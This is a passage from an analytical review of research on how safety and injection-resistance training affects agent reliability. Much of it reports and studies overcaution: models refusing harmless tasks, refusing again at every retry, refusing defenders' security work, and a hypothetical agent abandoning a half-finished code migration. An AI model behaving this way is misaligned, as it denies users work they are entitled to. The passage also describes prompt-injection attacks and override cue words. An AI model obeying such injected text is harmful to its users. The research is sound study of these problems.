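Xie and colleagues, whose team includes the lead author of *Safety Tax*, tested this idea. They had s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model above, rewrite the safety examples in its own words, and then trained it on the results. Where a rewrite rambled or commented on the task, they used the original text. The model's average accuracy on four reasoning tests fell from 57.8% to 18.5% after training on the original DirectRefusal examples, but only to 48.7% after training on the rewritten ones. Safety was slightly lower with the rewrites, at 96.3% instead of 99.5%. With another safety dataset, R1-ACT, rewriting the examples raised accuracy after training from 21.1% to 42.3% and left average safety unchanged.

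They also found that increasing the number of original examples from 100 to 600 reduced accuracy from 56.6% to 16.4% and made the model's answers to maths problems less like those of the untrained model. When they held the number at 600 and increased the share of rewritten examples from none to all, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. The two experiments appear to share one condition, 600 examples with no rewriting, but the reported accuracy for it is 16.4% in the first and 29.0% in the second, so the trend is more trustworthy than the individual figures.

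Much of the damage from safety fine-tuning may come with little extra safety. Xie and colleagues found that training on just 10 examples raised average safety scores from 38.3% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the dataset, though these models also refused many harmless prompts. They don't report how well these models reasoned, so it is unclear how much of the damage the smaller training sets avoided.

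The results also depended on how the weights were updated. Xie and colleagues tried QLoRA, a version of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Using QLoRA with the rewritten examples raised safety to 98.7% and left reasoning accuracy at 59.2%, slightly above its starting level. Using it with the original examples changed neither score much, so the learning rate may have been too low for the model to learn from them.

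### What these tests leave out

The reasoning tests consist of separate questions. AIME24 has 30 competition maths problems, MATH500 has 500 maths problems, and GPQA has multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science. The model reasons and gives one answer to each question. It doesn't have to call a tool, respond to an error message or work with the results of an earlier mistake.

Long reasoning is itself a chain of dependent steps, so these scores may already include some compounding. After SafeChain training, s1.1-32B kept 95% of its original score on MATH500 but only 75% on the harder AIME24. A small loss at each reasoning step would produce this pattern. But the AIME24 drop was from 12 correct answers to 9, and competition problems differ from ordinary ones in more than length. The final scores also don't show whether the model reasoned badly, stopped early or refused.

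The tests also don't cover everything an agent needs. A model might solve every competition problem and still fail at a task because it puts a file path in the wrong field. Losing the ability to solve those problems might not stop it from editing a login module well.

### AgentAlign

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) designed the safety training in *AgentAlign* specifically for agents. They had found that models that refused around 90% of harmful questions in conversation refused fewer than 20% of harmful tasks involving tools. Ordinary refusal training had evidently not prepared these models for such tasks.

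To build their training data, they had a language model propose sequences of actions that could serve a harmful purpose, such as searching for content, altering it and posting the result. They reviewed these by hand and kept 240. They then used 86 simulated tools to turn each sequence into specific requests, some harmful and some legitimate. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote refusals for the harmful requests, and Mistral-Large carried out the legitimate ones, producing full records of tool calls. Including 4,010 general tool-use examples from other datasets, the collection totaled 18,749.

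Zhang and colleagues used LoRA or a close variant to train three models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters each. They tested the models on AgentHarm, a benchmark with 176 harmful tasks and 176 matching benign ones. The benchmark gives partial credit for steps such as making the right tool calls with the right arguments, and also counts how many tasks earn full marks.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Average score on benign tasks | Benign tasks with full marks |
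|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0% → 79.5% | 69.1% → 63.3% | 35.8% → 35.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 21.6% → 85.8% | 53.4% → 64.2% | 16.5% → 36.4% |
| Functionary-Small-v3.2 | 52.8% → 88.6% | 45.9% → 53.5% | 21.0% → 27.3% |

Only Ministral, which had the highest benign score before training, got worse. Refusals explain only part of its loss. It refused 2.8% of benign tasks after training, but its average score on the tasks it accepted also fell, from 69.1% to 65.2%.

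The other two models improved, probably because the data also gave them practice with tools. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B without the legitimate requests from their own collection, its benign score was about 35%, compared with 64.2% with the full dataset. They warn that too many training updates made models refuse legitimate requests, and recommend going through the data about once.

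### The retest

*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (Sun, Liu and Weng, 2026), by a different team from SAVeR²'s developers, reports a much greater loss of tool-use skill after training Qwen3-4B on the AgentAlign data. The model became safer, handling 100% of AgentHarm's harmful tasks safely, up from 60.8%. But its accuracy fell from 64.0% to 17.0% on BFCL Multi-Turn, a test of multi-step tool use, and from 85.6% to 64.8% on API-Bank, a test of simpler tool use. The researchers attribute these drops to the model having learned to refuse or avoid tool calls.

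BFCL Multi-Turn has 200 tasks in a simulated environment that responds to the agent's actions. Each task requires several actions in sequence, and its scorer compares the final state of the environment with the correct one. The version of API-Bank they used has 207 tasks and 48 tools for things like scheduling and banking, and its scorer compares the agent's tool calls with the correct calls.

Sun and colleagues argue that their results disagree with AgentAlign's because their tests are harder and more realistic than AgentHarm's benign tasks. Partial credit can hide losses. If an agent's success rate on each call falls from 95% to 85%, its average credit over five calls falls by only 10 points, but its chance of getting all five right falls from 77% to 44%. But partial credit can't be the whole explanation, because the share of tasks with full marks in AgentAlign's results didn't fall for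 any of the three models.

The tasks may matter more. AgentHarm's benign tasks are legitimate counterparts of harmful ones, as are many of the legitimate requests in the AgentAlign data. BFCL's tasks are ordinary tool use unrelated to harmful tasks, so they better test whether the training damaged skills outside its subject.

Sun and colleagues also trained differently, updating all the weights of a newer, smaller model, while Zhang and colleagues trained only a small set of additional weights. Qwen3-4B was already good at tool use, so it had less to learn from records of another model's tool calls, and training on them could have replaced behavior that already worked. Xie and colleagues found this kind of damage in reasoning, but nobody has tested whether it happened here. Neither the Sun paper nor the Zhang paper reports running both sets of utility tests on the same fine-tuned models,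 which would show how much of the disagreement comes from the tests and how much from the training.

### Could the loss come from compounding?

The loss was much larger on BFCL's multi-step tasks than on API-Bank's simpler ones, which is consistent with a small loss on each call building up over a task. A simple calculation, which neither paper makes, illustrates this. Safety training cut the API-Bank score from 85.6 to 64.8, or 75.7% of its original value, and the BFCL score from 64.0 to 17.0, or 26.6%. If the success rate of each call fell to 75.7% of its original value, a task with n dependent calls would keep a share 0.757^n of its original success rate. That share is 32.8% for four calls and 24.9% for five, so about five dependent calls would produce a loss as large as BFCL's.

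The API-Bank score may count individual calls rather than tasks. The published percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 284, but not out of 207, the number of tasks.

Even so, the match is weak evidence, because almost any two losses of this kind would fit some value of n, and Sun and colleagues don't say how many calls a BFCL task requires. The original model's scores also imply a different n. If it gets each call right 85.6% of the time and completes 64.0% of BFCL tasks, S = p^n gives an n of about 2.9. The fine-tuned model should then complete about 29% of the tasks, but it completed only 17%. Compounding at the API-Bank rate would therefore explain much of the loss but not all of it.

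A fixed loss could produce the same scores without any errors compounding. This would happen if the fine-tuned model declined to use tools at all on about 73% of the BFCL tasks it could previously do, and on about 24% of those in API-Bank. Breaking the failures down into refusals, avoided calls and badly formatted calls would help to show whether errors compounded, but Sun and colleagues don't do this.

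It is also unclear how much of the damage came from the safety content. The AgentAlign data contains ordinary tool use as well as refusals, and Sun and colleagues report no comparison model trained only on the ordinary part. If such a model's tool use had also collapsed, the cause would be the fine-tuning itself, or a mismatch between the data's format and the one Qwen3 expects. The result comes from a single model.

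### Earlier tasks in the same session

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the loss changed during a session. Before each test task, they had the agent complete up to 20 ordinary tasks, which remained in its prompt.

| Earlier tasks | BFCL, original | BFCL, fine-tuned | API-Bank, original | API-Bank, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.0% | 17.0% | 85.6% | 64.8% |
| 5 | 68.5% | 17.5% | 85.6% | 63.0% |
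| 10 | 64.5% | 18.5% | 84.5% | 62.0% |
| 20 | 65.5% | 14.0% | 82.4% | 60.2% |

The loss of tool-use skill barely changed as the number of earlier tasks grew. On BFCL, the fine-tuned model scored lowest after 20 earlier tasks, with six fewer successes out of 200 than at the start, which could easily be chance. On API-Bank, both versions of the model declined slightly, and the ratio between their scores fell only from 0.76 to 0.73.

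This is evidence against a strongly self-reinforcing loss, in which each avoided tool call makes the model more likely to avoid the next. Such a loss would have been plausible given a separate experiment, in which Sun and colleagues replaced the original Qwen3-4B's responses to the earlier tasks with short, agreeable text and no tool calls. After 20 such responses, its BFCL score fell from 66.0% to 53.0% and its API-Bank score from 84.9% to 66.9%. The researchers suggest that the model learned from its history that it could answer with plain text. The fine-tuned model showed no comparable decline, perhaps because it still used tools on most of the earlier tasks, or because its BFCL score was already low.

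However, the earlier tasks were independent of the test task, so a mistake in one didn't leave a wrong file or a missing record for the agent to deal with later. The flat scores therefore show that a longer session didn't add much to the loss, but they can't show whether errors compound within a task.

### Training agents when to act and when to refuse

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) describes MOSAIC, a training method that avoids much of this loss. At each step, the agent writes a plan, adds an explicit safety check if it judges one worthwhile, and then calls a tool, gives a final answer or refuses. Refusal is itself a tool, which requires a reason and ends the task.

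The model learns from its own attempts instead of copying ready-made refusals. It tries each training task four times, and another language model compares every pair of attempts and picks the safer and more appropriate one. An attempt that completes the task should therefore beat one that refuses if the task is harmless, and lose to it if the task is harmful. Each attempt earns 1 point per win and half a point per tie, for a maximum of 3. It can earn up to 2 more points for correctly formatted output, and it loses points for turns longer than 400 tokens. Training then makes higher-scoring attempts more likely.

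Agarwal and colleagues tested four openly available models on benchmarks they had not used for training. The benign tasks in the table come from Agent Security Bench and the harmful ones from AgentHarm.

| Model | Benign tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90% → 84% | 74% → 87% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 44% → 85% | 86% → 89% |
| Phi-4 | 78% → 91% | 94% → 88% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 84% → 79% | 98% → 98% |

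The apparent loss for Qwen2.5-7B is probably due to chance, because six further training runs averaged 92%. The model improved from 21.0% to 28.5% on BFCL's basic multi-turn tasks and gained one or two points on three harder versions. Sun and colleagues found the opposite on the same benchmark.

The comparison isn't direct, though. Qwen2.5-7B initially completed only about a fifth of the BFCL tasks, so it had much more room to improve than a model that completed 64%. Its gain was 15 extra successes out of 200 tasks, and Agarwal and colleagues didn't report BFCL results for their other models. Two of those became clearly better at benign tasks, but Phi-4 also became less safe, and Qwen3-30B completed slightly fewer benign tasks.

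MOSAIC's gains may not come from its safety training. It also rewards correct formatting and penalises long turns, both of which could help an agent on any task. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which improved most, cut its output per turn on benign AgentHarm tasks from 1,172 tokens to 262. Agarwal and colleagues never trained a model without the length penalty, so they can't separate its effect from that of the other training. The combined effect may be all that matters to a developer choosing a training method, but it doesn't show that learning to refuse leaves tool-use skill intact. Safety training could still reduce that skill, with the practice using tools more than making up for the loss.

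MOSAIC probably benefits from training the model on text it wrote itself. Xie and colleagues found that safety examples damaged reasoning less when the model had rewritten them in its own words, and reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts should have a similar effect. The reward also covers the whole run, including the tool calls, so an agent can't score well on legitimate tasks by writing a polite reply without doing the work.

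### Why safe behaviour transfers poorly to new tasks

Even well-designed training covers only a sample of the tasks an agent will meet. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that safe execution is harder to carry over to new tasks than execution alone, because the right safe action depends on the task in a more complicated way. For example, an agent creating a customer account without regard for safety enters whatever name and email address it is given and saves the record. A safe agent has to notice an invalid address and warn the user before it continues, so a small change in the request can call for a different action.

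They prove a version of this claim for a simple control problem, in which a controller steers a system towards a goal. A controller that ignores safety assumes that disturbances average out, while a safe one prepares for the worst case. Both are functions of the task, and the proof compares their Lipschitz constants. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most that its output can change for each unit of change in its input, and functions with large constants are generally harder to learn from examples. Under certain conditions,

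Lip(safe) ≥ c × Lip(unsafe), with c = α³ / (‖A‖(2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)).

Here ‖A‖ measures how strongly the system's current state carries over to the next moment, and ‖B‖ measures how strongly the controller's actions affect the state. R sets the penalty on those actions, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how these properties align. As ‖A‖ approaches zero with the other quantities fixed, c grows without limit, so safe control can be far harder to learn. In other cases c is below 1 and the theorem doesn't show that safe control is harder, although the safe controller consistently had the larger constant in simulations.

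Slutzky and colleagues also tested the idea on a language-model agent. They trained Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, to imitate GPT-5.2 on office tasks such as creating customer records. They used two versions of GPT-5.2 as teachers, a safe one with safety rules to follow and an unsafe one without them. On tasks from the training set, the small model imitated both about equally well, with errors of 16.5 for the safe teacher and 15.8 for the unsafe one. On new tasks, the error rose to 25.9 with the safe teacher but only to 16.9 with the unsafe one.

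If this holds for larger agents, safety training could appear harmless on tasks like those in the training data but cause problems on unfamiliar ones. That would fit the contrast between AgentAlign's results and the retest. Long workflows might be especially vulnerable because they give an agent more chances to reach a situation its training didn't cover. But the experiment measured how closely the small model copied its teacher, not whether it completed the tasks. A model that copies a safe teacher poorly might skip a necessary warning or stop to give an unnecessary one, and only the unnecessary warning would make it less reliable at legitimate work.

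## Training agents to resist malicious instructions

Agents can also do harm that their users never asked for. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a file. An agent that mistakes these instructions for its user's might send private data to a stranger or delete the wrong files.

Developers can train a model to ignore malicious instructions in the material it reads. This is risky for an agent, because after the first step most of the information it needs comes from that same untrusted material. A model that learns to ignore too much of it could fail at any point in a workflow.

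### StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign

In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) separated trusted instructions from untrusted data with special markers, and filtered those markers out of the data so that attackers couldn't forge them. They then fine-tuned a model on ordinary requests, leaving at least half of them unchanged. In the rest, they added a second instruction to the data and trained the model to answer only the original instruction.

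Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, also showed the model what not to write. Each of their training examples has an input x that contains an injected instruction, a preferred response y₁ that carries out the legitimate instruction, and a rejected response y₂ that carries out the injected one. Training minimises

L = −log σ(β[log(π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)) − log(π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x))]),

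where π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the original, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β, here 0.1, affects how far the model drifts from the original. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. The preferred response is an ordinary answer, not a refusal, because the model is supposed to do the job and ignore the injection.

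Both methods seemed to do little harm to performance in tests of single answers. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a model's answers beat those of a reference model, StruQ changed the win rate from 67.2% to 67.6% for Llama-7B and from 80.0% to 78.7% for Mistral-7B. On a later version of the test, SecAlign caused no drop for Llama-3-8B or Mistral-7B, though StruQ lowered Llama-3-8B's score by about 4.5 points.

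*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) revises SecAlign in three ways. It varies the position of the injected instructions, has the original model write the training responses, and gives untrusted data its own message type, called "input". All three methods made simple attacks succeed far less often in their developers' tests, but stronger attacks still get through.

### The Autonomy Tax

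In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested whether this training makes agents fail at harmless work. They gave each agent up to ten steps for each of the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack jobs. They compared StruQ and SecAlign versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B with the original models, and also tested Meta SecAlign, which is built on Llama-3.1-8B. To test whether the models would treat harmless text as an attack, they added attack-like phrases to 30% of tool results.

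| Model | First step failed | Completed | Hit the ten-step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 3.1% | 86.6% | 13.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, StruQ | 77.3% | 80.4% | 19.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, SecAlign | 47.4% | 63.9% | 36.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta SecAlign | 5.2% | 85.6% | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 2.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| Mistral-7B, StruQ | 76.3% | 14.4% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B, SecAlign | 46.4% | 1.0% | 99.0% |

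The added phrases can't have caused the failures at the first step, because the agent hasn't read any tool results by then. The StruQ models mostly wrote output that the program couldn't interpret as an action, while the SecAlign models refused. In one case, when the user asked for a quarterly report in the documents folder, the SecAlign version of Llama replied that it couldn't interact with file systems, although its prompt listed the tools for doing so.

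A refusal would end the run in Codex, but Li and Zhao's program treats refusals and unreadable actions as recoverable errors. It tells the model that the attempt failed, asks for a different approach and counts the retry as a new step. Li and Zhao argue that this turns one failure into many, an effect they call cascade amplification, because the model keeps refusing for the same reason until it runs out of steps.

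In one example, the user asks the agent to check a bank balance and move $500 to savings if the balance is above $1,000. The SecAlign version of Mistral checks the balance, and the tool returns $1,247.50. At step 2 the model takes no action and writes that it can't proceed with financial transactions. The program retries, and the model gives the same reply at every step up to the tenth.

Li and Zhao blame the financial terms in the tool result. But the request had already mentioned a bank account and sums of money, and the model still carried out step 1. They also compare this run with the original Llama's, which finished in three steps, rather than with the original Mistral, which hit the limit on half of all tasks.

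Meta SecAlign completed only one task fewer than the original Llama-3-8B. The comparison is imperfect because Meta SecAlign is built on the newer Llama-3.1-8B, and Li and Zhao give no completion rate for that model without the training. When they labelled tool results as "input" in a separate run, as Meta SecAlign's developers intended, the model completed 89.7% of tasks and refused nothing.

### Did the agents do the tasks correctly?

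In every row of the table, the completion rate and the share of runs that hit the limit add up to 100%, so no share is left for runs that ended with a wrong answer. Li and Zhao define completion in one appendix as finishing with the correct result, but elsewhere they write that the program accepts a final answer even if it is wrong.

The figures fit the looser definition. Under the stricter one, Llama-3-8B would have solved 86.6% of the tasks and never given a wrong final answer. The Meta SecAlign paper (Chen et al.) did check whether agents achieved the user's goal on the same 97 tasks, and it reported success rates of 79.4% for GPT-4o and 80.4% for GPT-5, both far more capable models than Llama-3-8B.

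Judging by the step counts, some completions also appear to have been empty. The StruQ version of Llama took a valid first action in only 22 runs, yet 40 runs ended within two steps. So at least 18 runs must have failed at step 1 and given a final answer at step 2, without a successful tool call. AgentDojo's tasks are built around tool calls, so these agents probably hadn't done the work.

The study therefore seems to measure how often agents stop on their own within ten steps. StruQ's score dropped by 6.2 points on Llama, but the real loss of reliability could be much larger if many of its runs ended with wrong answers. The loss could also be smaller than it appears if the original models got many answers wrong too, because they had fewer correct ones to lose.

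### Does one failure lead to the next?

Li and Zhao's main evidence for a cascade is that runs either finish early or cluster at step ten. A step limit necessarily produces such a cluster, because it stops every unfinished run at the same point, whether the agent was stuck, slow or about to finish.

Their figures allow a better test, because we can calculate the share of ongoing runs that ended in each stretch. If each refusal made the next more likely, the SecAlign agent should fall further behind the original as refusals built up in its prompt.

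| Steps | Original Llama-3-8B | With SecAlign | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 44 of 97 (45%) | 28 of 97 (29%) | 0.64 |
| 3–5 | 28 of 53 (53%) | 21 of 69 (30%) | 0.58 |
| 6–9 | 12 of 25 (48%) | 13 of 48 (27%) | 0.56 |

The ratio falls only slightly, so there is little sign of a strongly self-reinforcing loss. This is a rough test, because the runs still going at step 6 involve different tasks in the two columns, and a run can end without the agent succeeding.

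On Llama, the retries seem to have reduced the damage. The SecAlign version refused at the first step in 46 runs, but only 35 runs hit the limit, so at least 11 recovered enough to finish. In a program like Codex, all 46 would have ended immediately, which would have been a fixed and larger loss. With StruQ, at least 56 of the 75 runs that failed at the first step went on to finish, though some of these were the empty completions described above.

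Li and Zhao also report an amplification factor of 2.7 for SecAlign on Llama. This is the share of runs that hit the step limit with SecAlign (36.1%) divided by the share without it (13.4%). It shows how much more often the trained agent ran out of steps, but not whether early failures caused later ones.

Mistral's failures are harder to attribute to a bad first action. Its SecAlign version took a valid first action in 52 of 97 runs but finished only one, so at least 51 runs started properly and went wrong later, as in the bank example.

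The added phrases may have caused some of these later failures. When 30% of tool results contain one, the chance that an agent sees at least one in n results is 1 − 0.7^n, which is 66% for three results and 94% for eight. If each phrase stopped the agent half the time, only 44% of runs would get through five results. This would be a per-step loss, but its size would depend on the experimenters' choice of 30%. Ordinary files and emails rarely contain such phrases, and Li and Zhao don't compare these runs with runs that had no added phrases.

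The same failure may also have kept recurring. Li and Zhao set the models to choose the most likely next token every time, so a prompt that has barely changed tends to produce the same reply. To test whether refusals cause more refusals, they could have inserted refusals into the history of a run that was going well, as Sinha and colleagues did with wrong sums. They could also have deleted the refusal at step 2 of the bank task and let the agent try again.

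The study also cannot show whether the loss grows with task length, because Li and Zhao group runs by the number of steps the agent took instead of the number the task requires. The training they are testing affects how many steps the agent takes.

### Learning surface cues instead of intent

Li and Zhao propose a single cause for all these failures. The attacks in the training data tend to use words such as "ignore" and "override" and to come late in the prompt. A model can therefore score well in training by reacting to these surface cues, without learning to recognise what a piece of text is meant to make it do.

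The test used 61 harmless technical texts that contain such words. Thirty were on general subjects, such as compiler options, and 31 were about security. The original models refused none of them.

| Model | General texts refused | Security texts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, StruQ | 21 of 30 | 22 of 31 |
| Llama-3-8B, SecAlign | 1 of 30 | 14 of 31 |
| Mistral-7B, SecAlign | 2 of 30 | 20 of 31 |

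The StruQ model seems to have reacted to the words wherever they appeared, while the SecAlign models reacted mainly when the text was also about security. For example, the SecAlign models accepted a text about overriding timeout settings but refused one about bypassing certificate checks on a development machine.

These rates don't measure how often the models would refuse ordinary technical work. Li and Zhao picked the texts from a larger pool because the original models accepted them and trained ones refused them, so the selection itself produced some of the gap between the models. The contrast between general and security texts is more informative. Li and Zhao also report a refusal rate of 0.2% for Meta SecAlign, but that figure can't come from these 61 texts, since even one refusal would be 1.6%.

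An earlier study from the same group, *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), suggests that position is a stronger cue than vocabulary. The researchers put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt. On general-knowledge questions, the SecAlign version of Mistral gave no usable answer to 1.1% of the questions that came first and 89.6% of those that came second, compared with 2.7% and 2.3% for the original model. With five questions in a prompt, the StruQ version of Mistral answered the first question far more often than the later ones.

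The StruQ version of Llama showed a similar gap, leaving 6% of questions unanswered when they came first and 90% when they came second. But the researchers put the second question in a part of Llama's prompt labelled as input, and StruQ trains models to ignore instructions in data. The Mistral prompt had no such label, so its results are better evidence that position alone matters.

Suspicious words had much less effect in that study. The researchers asked models to judge whether 113 harmless prompts containing such words were attacks. The original Llama misjudged 7% of them, compared with 12% for the StruQ version and 16% for the SecAlign version. On Mistral, SecAlign reduced the errors from about 3% to none.

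The SecAlign models more likely learned to refuse during training, since suspicious words also can't explain why an agent would refuse to look for a quarterly report. Li and Zhao describe training data in which a user asks to see a file that contains a malicious command, and the preferred response is to decline and warn the user. In the original method, the preferred response would do what the user asked. If their description is accurate, the first-step refusals are better evidence about refusal training than about SecAlign as its developers designed it.

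The prompt format may also have contributed. Chen and colleagues warn that SecAlign models can perform unpredictably when the format differs from the one used in training. Their format for Llama-3-8B puts trusted instructions in the system message and untrusted data in the user message. Li and Zhao's template puts the task itself in the user message, where a model trained in the original way would have learned to disregard instructions. Li and Zhao did check for a format problem with StruQ. They removed the tags that StruQ adds and then read each action. They also checked the invalid outputs by hand and found that most had other faults.

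### Larger models and checked answers

SecAlign's developers later found that it can make an agent fail at most tasks. When Chen and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model, the success rate on AgentDojo, which checks the outcome of each task, fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. The model's score on MMLU, a single-answer test of general knowledge, fell only from 86.3% to 85.8%, so testing on MMLU alone would have missed most of the harm.

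Researchers traced much of the damage from SecAlign training to the position of the injected instructions. The training examples always placed them at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. At the start of an AgentDojo task, the user's request comes last, after the general instructions in the system message. In one example, the user asked a model trained this way to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, and the model returned an empty reply.

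Meta SecAlign places about half of the injected instructions at the beginning of the data. It also replaces the training responses written by an old OpenAI model with responses from the model about to be trained. It tests the two changes separately on Llama-3.3-70B.

| Who wrote the training responses | Position of injected instructions | AgentDojo tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No security training | – | 59.8% |
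| Old OpenAI model (SecAlign) | End only | 6.2% |
| The model itself | End only | 15.5% |
| Old OpenAI model | Varied | 15.5% |
| GPT-5 | Varied | 57.7% |
| The model itself (Meta SecAlign) | Varied | 84.5% |

Neither change was enough on its own. GPT-5 is a stronger model than Llama-3.3-70B, but its responses were less useful for training than Llama's own. This fits what Xie and colleagues found with reasoning models.

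The original Llama-3.3-70B often failed to produce a usable tool call or kept restarting its calls. The training happened to remove both faults, and the model's score rose from 59.8% to 84.5%. Chen and colleagues don't know why the training had this effect, and the rise doesn't mean that security training generally improves agents. Other models' scores fell slightly. Qwen3-4B went from 43.3% to 42.3%, Llama-4-Scout from 56.7% to 54.6%, and Qwen3.6-27B, released in April 2026, from 89.7% to 87.6%. These are losses of one or two tasks out of 97, small enough to be chance, although all three scores fell.

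Chen and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B with its reasoning switched off, so the result may not apply to agents that reason before each step. They also tested leading commercial models that have their own defences against injection. One of these, Gemini 3 Pro, completed 92.8% of the tasks, which shows that a model can have such defences and still achieve a high success rate. But nobody outside Google can run it without the defences to measure how much they lower its success rate.

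AgentDojo is also a fairly easy test. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that AgentDojo's tasks take about 3.5 steps on average, and that only 6 of the 97 require the agent to change its plan along the way. The AgentDyn benchmark has 60 tasks that average 7.1 steps, and all of them require replanning. Each task also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a shop's checkout page telling the customer to log in first, so an agent that ignored every instruction it found in its data would get stuck.

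Meta SecAlign completed 55% of these longer tasks, while the original Llama-3.3-70B completed only 10%. The original is a poor baseline because its trouble with tool calls may account for much of that gap. GPT-4o, which isn't known to have this problem, is a rough substitute. Meta SecAlign's success rate was 1.06 times GPT-4o's on AgentDojo and 1.03 times on the longer tasks. If Meta SecAlign lost much reliability at each step, that ratio should have fallen more as the tasks doubled in length.

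This comparison combines results from two teams with different set-ups, and GPT-4o is a different model with its own defences. Qwen3.6-27B would make a better test because it was good at AgentDojo before the training. Running it with and without Meta SecAlign on both benchmarks would show whether its two-point loss grows on longer tasks.

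## Refusing legitimate steps in the middle of a task

Many of the SecAlign agents in Li and Zhao's tests refused at the first step, before they had changed anything. A refusal later in a workflow can cause more trouble, because the agent may already have edited files or moved money, and someone has to find out which parts of the job it finished. If the run continues, the refusal stays in the prompt and could make the agent more likely to refuse again.

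### A refusal at step 30

Suppose the login job grows to about fifty steps because the user wants the agent to replace the whole login module and update every file that uses it. By step 29 the agent has written the new module, deleted the old one and updated eight of the eleven files. At step 30 it should write a test that tries hundreds of wrong passwords, to check that the new module locks an account after repeated failures. Instead, the model mistakes the test for a password-guessing tool and replies that it can't help anyone break into accounts. The reply contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

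If the agent had refused at step 1, the old module would still be there. Instead, three files now depend on a module that no longer exists, and the program may not start. Under the formula a × p^n, an early refusal and a late one each count as one failure, but the late one leaves the user worse off than before the job began. In this case the user can discard the working branch, but a sent email or a bank transfer is harder to reverse.

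Longer jobs also contain more steps that an agent could refuse. If it wrongly refuses 0.5% of steps, a test of single answers would show one refusal in 200 prompts, which looks harmless. Over fifty steps, 22% of jobs would include at least one refusal (1 − 0.995^50). The total is about the same if the agent never refuses 45 of the steps and refuses each of the other five 5% of the time. Real coding jobs are probably closer to this second pattern, because few of their steps look dangerous. In that case, the loss depends on how many dangerous-looking steps a job contains, and a long job without any would not be affected.

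What happens after a refusal depends on the program around the model. In Codex, the user could reply that the test is for their own code, and the agent might then continue with its refusal still in the history. Automatic retries like those in Li and Zhao's tests could add another refusal to the history each time.

### Tests of single requests

The best-known tests of over-refusal, XSTest and OR-Bench, were made before agents were common. They give a model harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, and count how many it refuses. As Liu and colleagues note, these tests established that safety training can cause over-refusal. But each test ends after one reply, so a refusal can't leave a file half edited, and the model doesn't read anything partway through a task that might trigger a refusal when the original request did not.

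Computer security is a hard case for refusal training, because defenders have to handle attackers' tools. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate single requests that student teams made while defending live systems in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of these requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. These figures count vague answers with no usable detail as refusals.

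The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of those without them, a ratio of 2.72. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning, but the percentages fit a simple split of the whole collection into about 120 requests with such words and the rest without them. The groups may therefore differ in their tasks as well as their wording, and refusal rates varied greatly by task. They were 43.8% for system hardening (closing weak points in a system), 34.3% for malware analysis, and zero for log analysis.

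Telling the models that the work was authorised seemed to increase refusals. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, compared with 11.6% of the others. They refused 50.0% of requests that contained both attack vocabulary and a claim of authorisation, but the published percentages imply that there were only about ten such requests. When Campbell and colleagues rephrased refused requests to remove the claims of authorisation, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that drop could be luck, since a second try with the original wording might also have succeeded.

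If the effect is real, it matters more for agents than for people. An agent's standing instructions often describe its role and permissions, and they remain in the prompt at every step. A sentence meant to prevent refusals could then make them more likely at each step. Campbell and colleagues point out that a person can rephrase a refused request, while an agent working alone may fail. At their measured rates, an agent that had to analyse malware and then harden the system would complete both steps 37% of the time, if the refusals were independent and each one ended the job. They didn't test any agents, though, and the models they used are now old.

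Newer models still show a trade-off in some cases. In tests of cybersecurity work in Claude Code, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic reports that the later Claude Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models and continued to help with benign security tasks.

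Legitimate work can trigger refusals because of the material it involves, as a case from July 2026 shows. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company, which hosts AI models and datasets, was investigating an attack on its own systems. It sent logs full of real attack commands to leading commercial models, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. The team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an openly available model that it could run on its own computers. Fortune (2026) reports that the commercial models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and quotes Hugging Face as saying they "refused a large part of that work". The two accounts don't make clear whether the models themselves refused or a separate filter blocked the requests.

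None of the students' requests for log analysis had been refused. Hugging Face may have had a different result because it submitted large volumes of attack material. An agent that opens such logs at step 12 would encounter the same material halfway through a task that had seemed harmless at the start.

### How access to tools changes refusal

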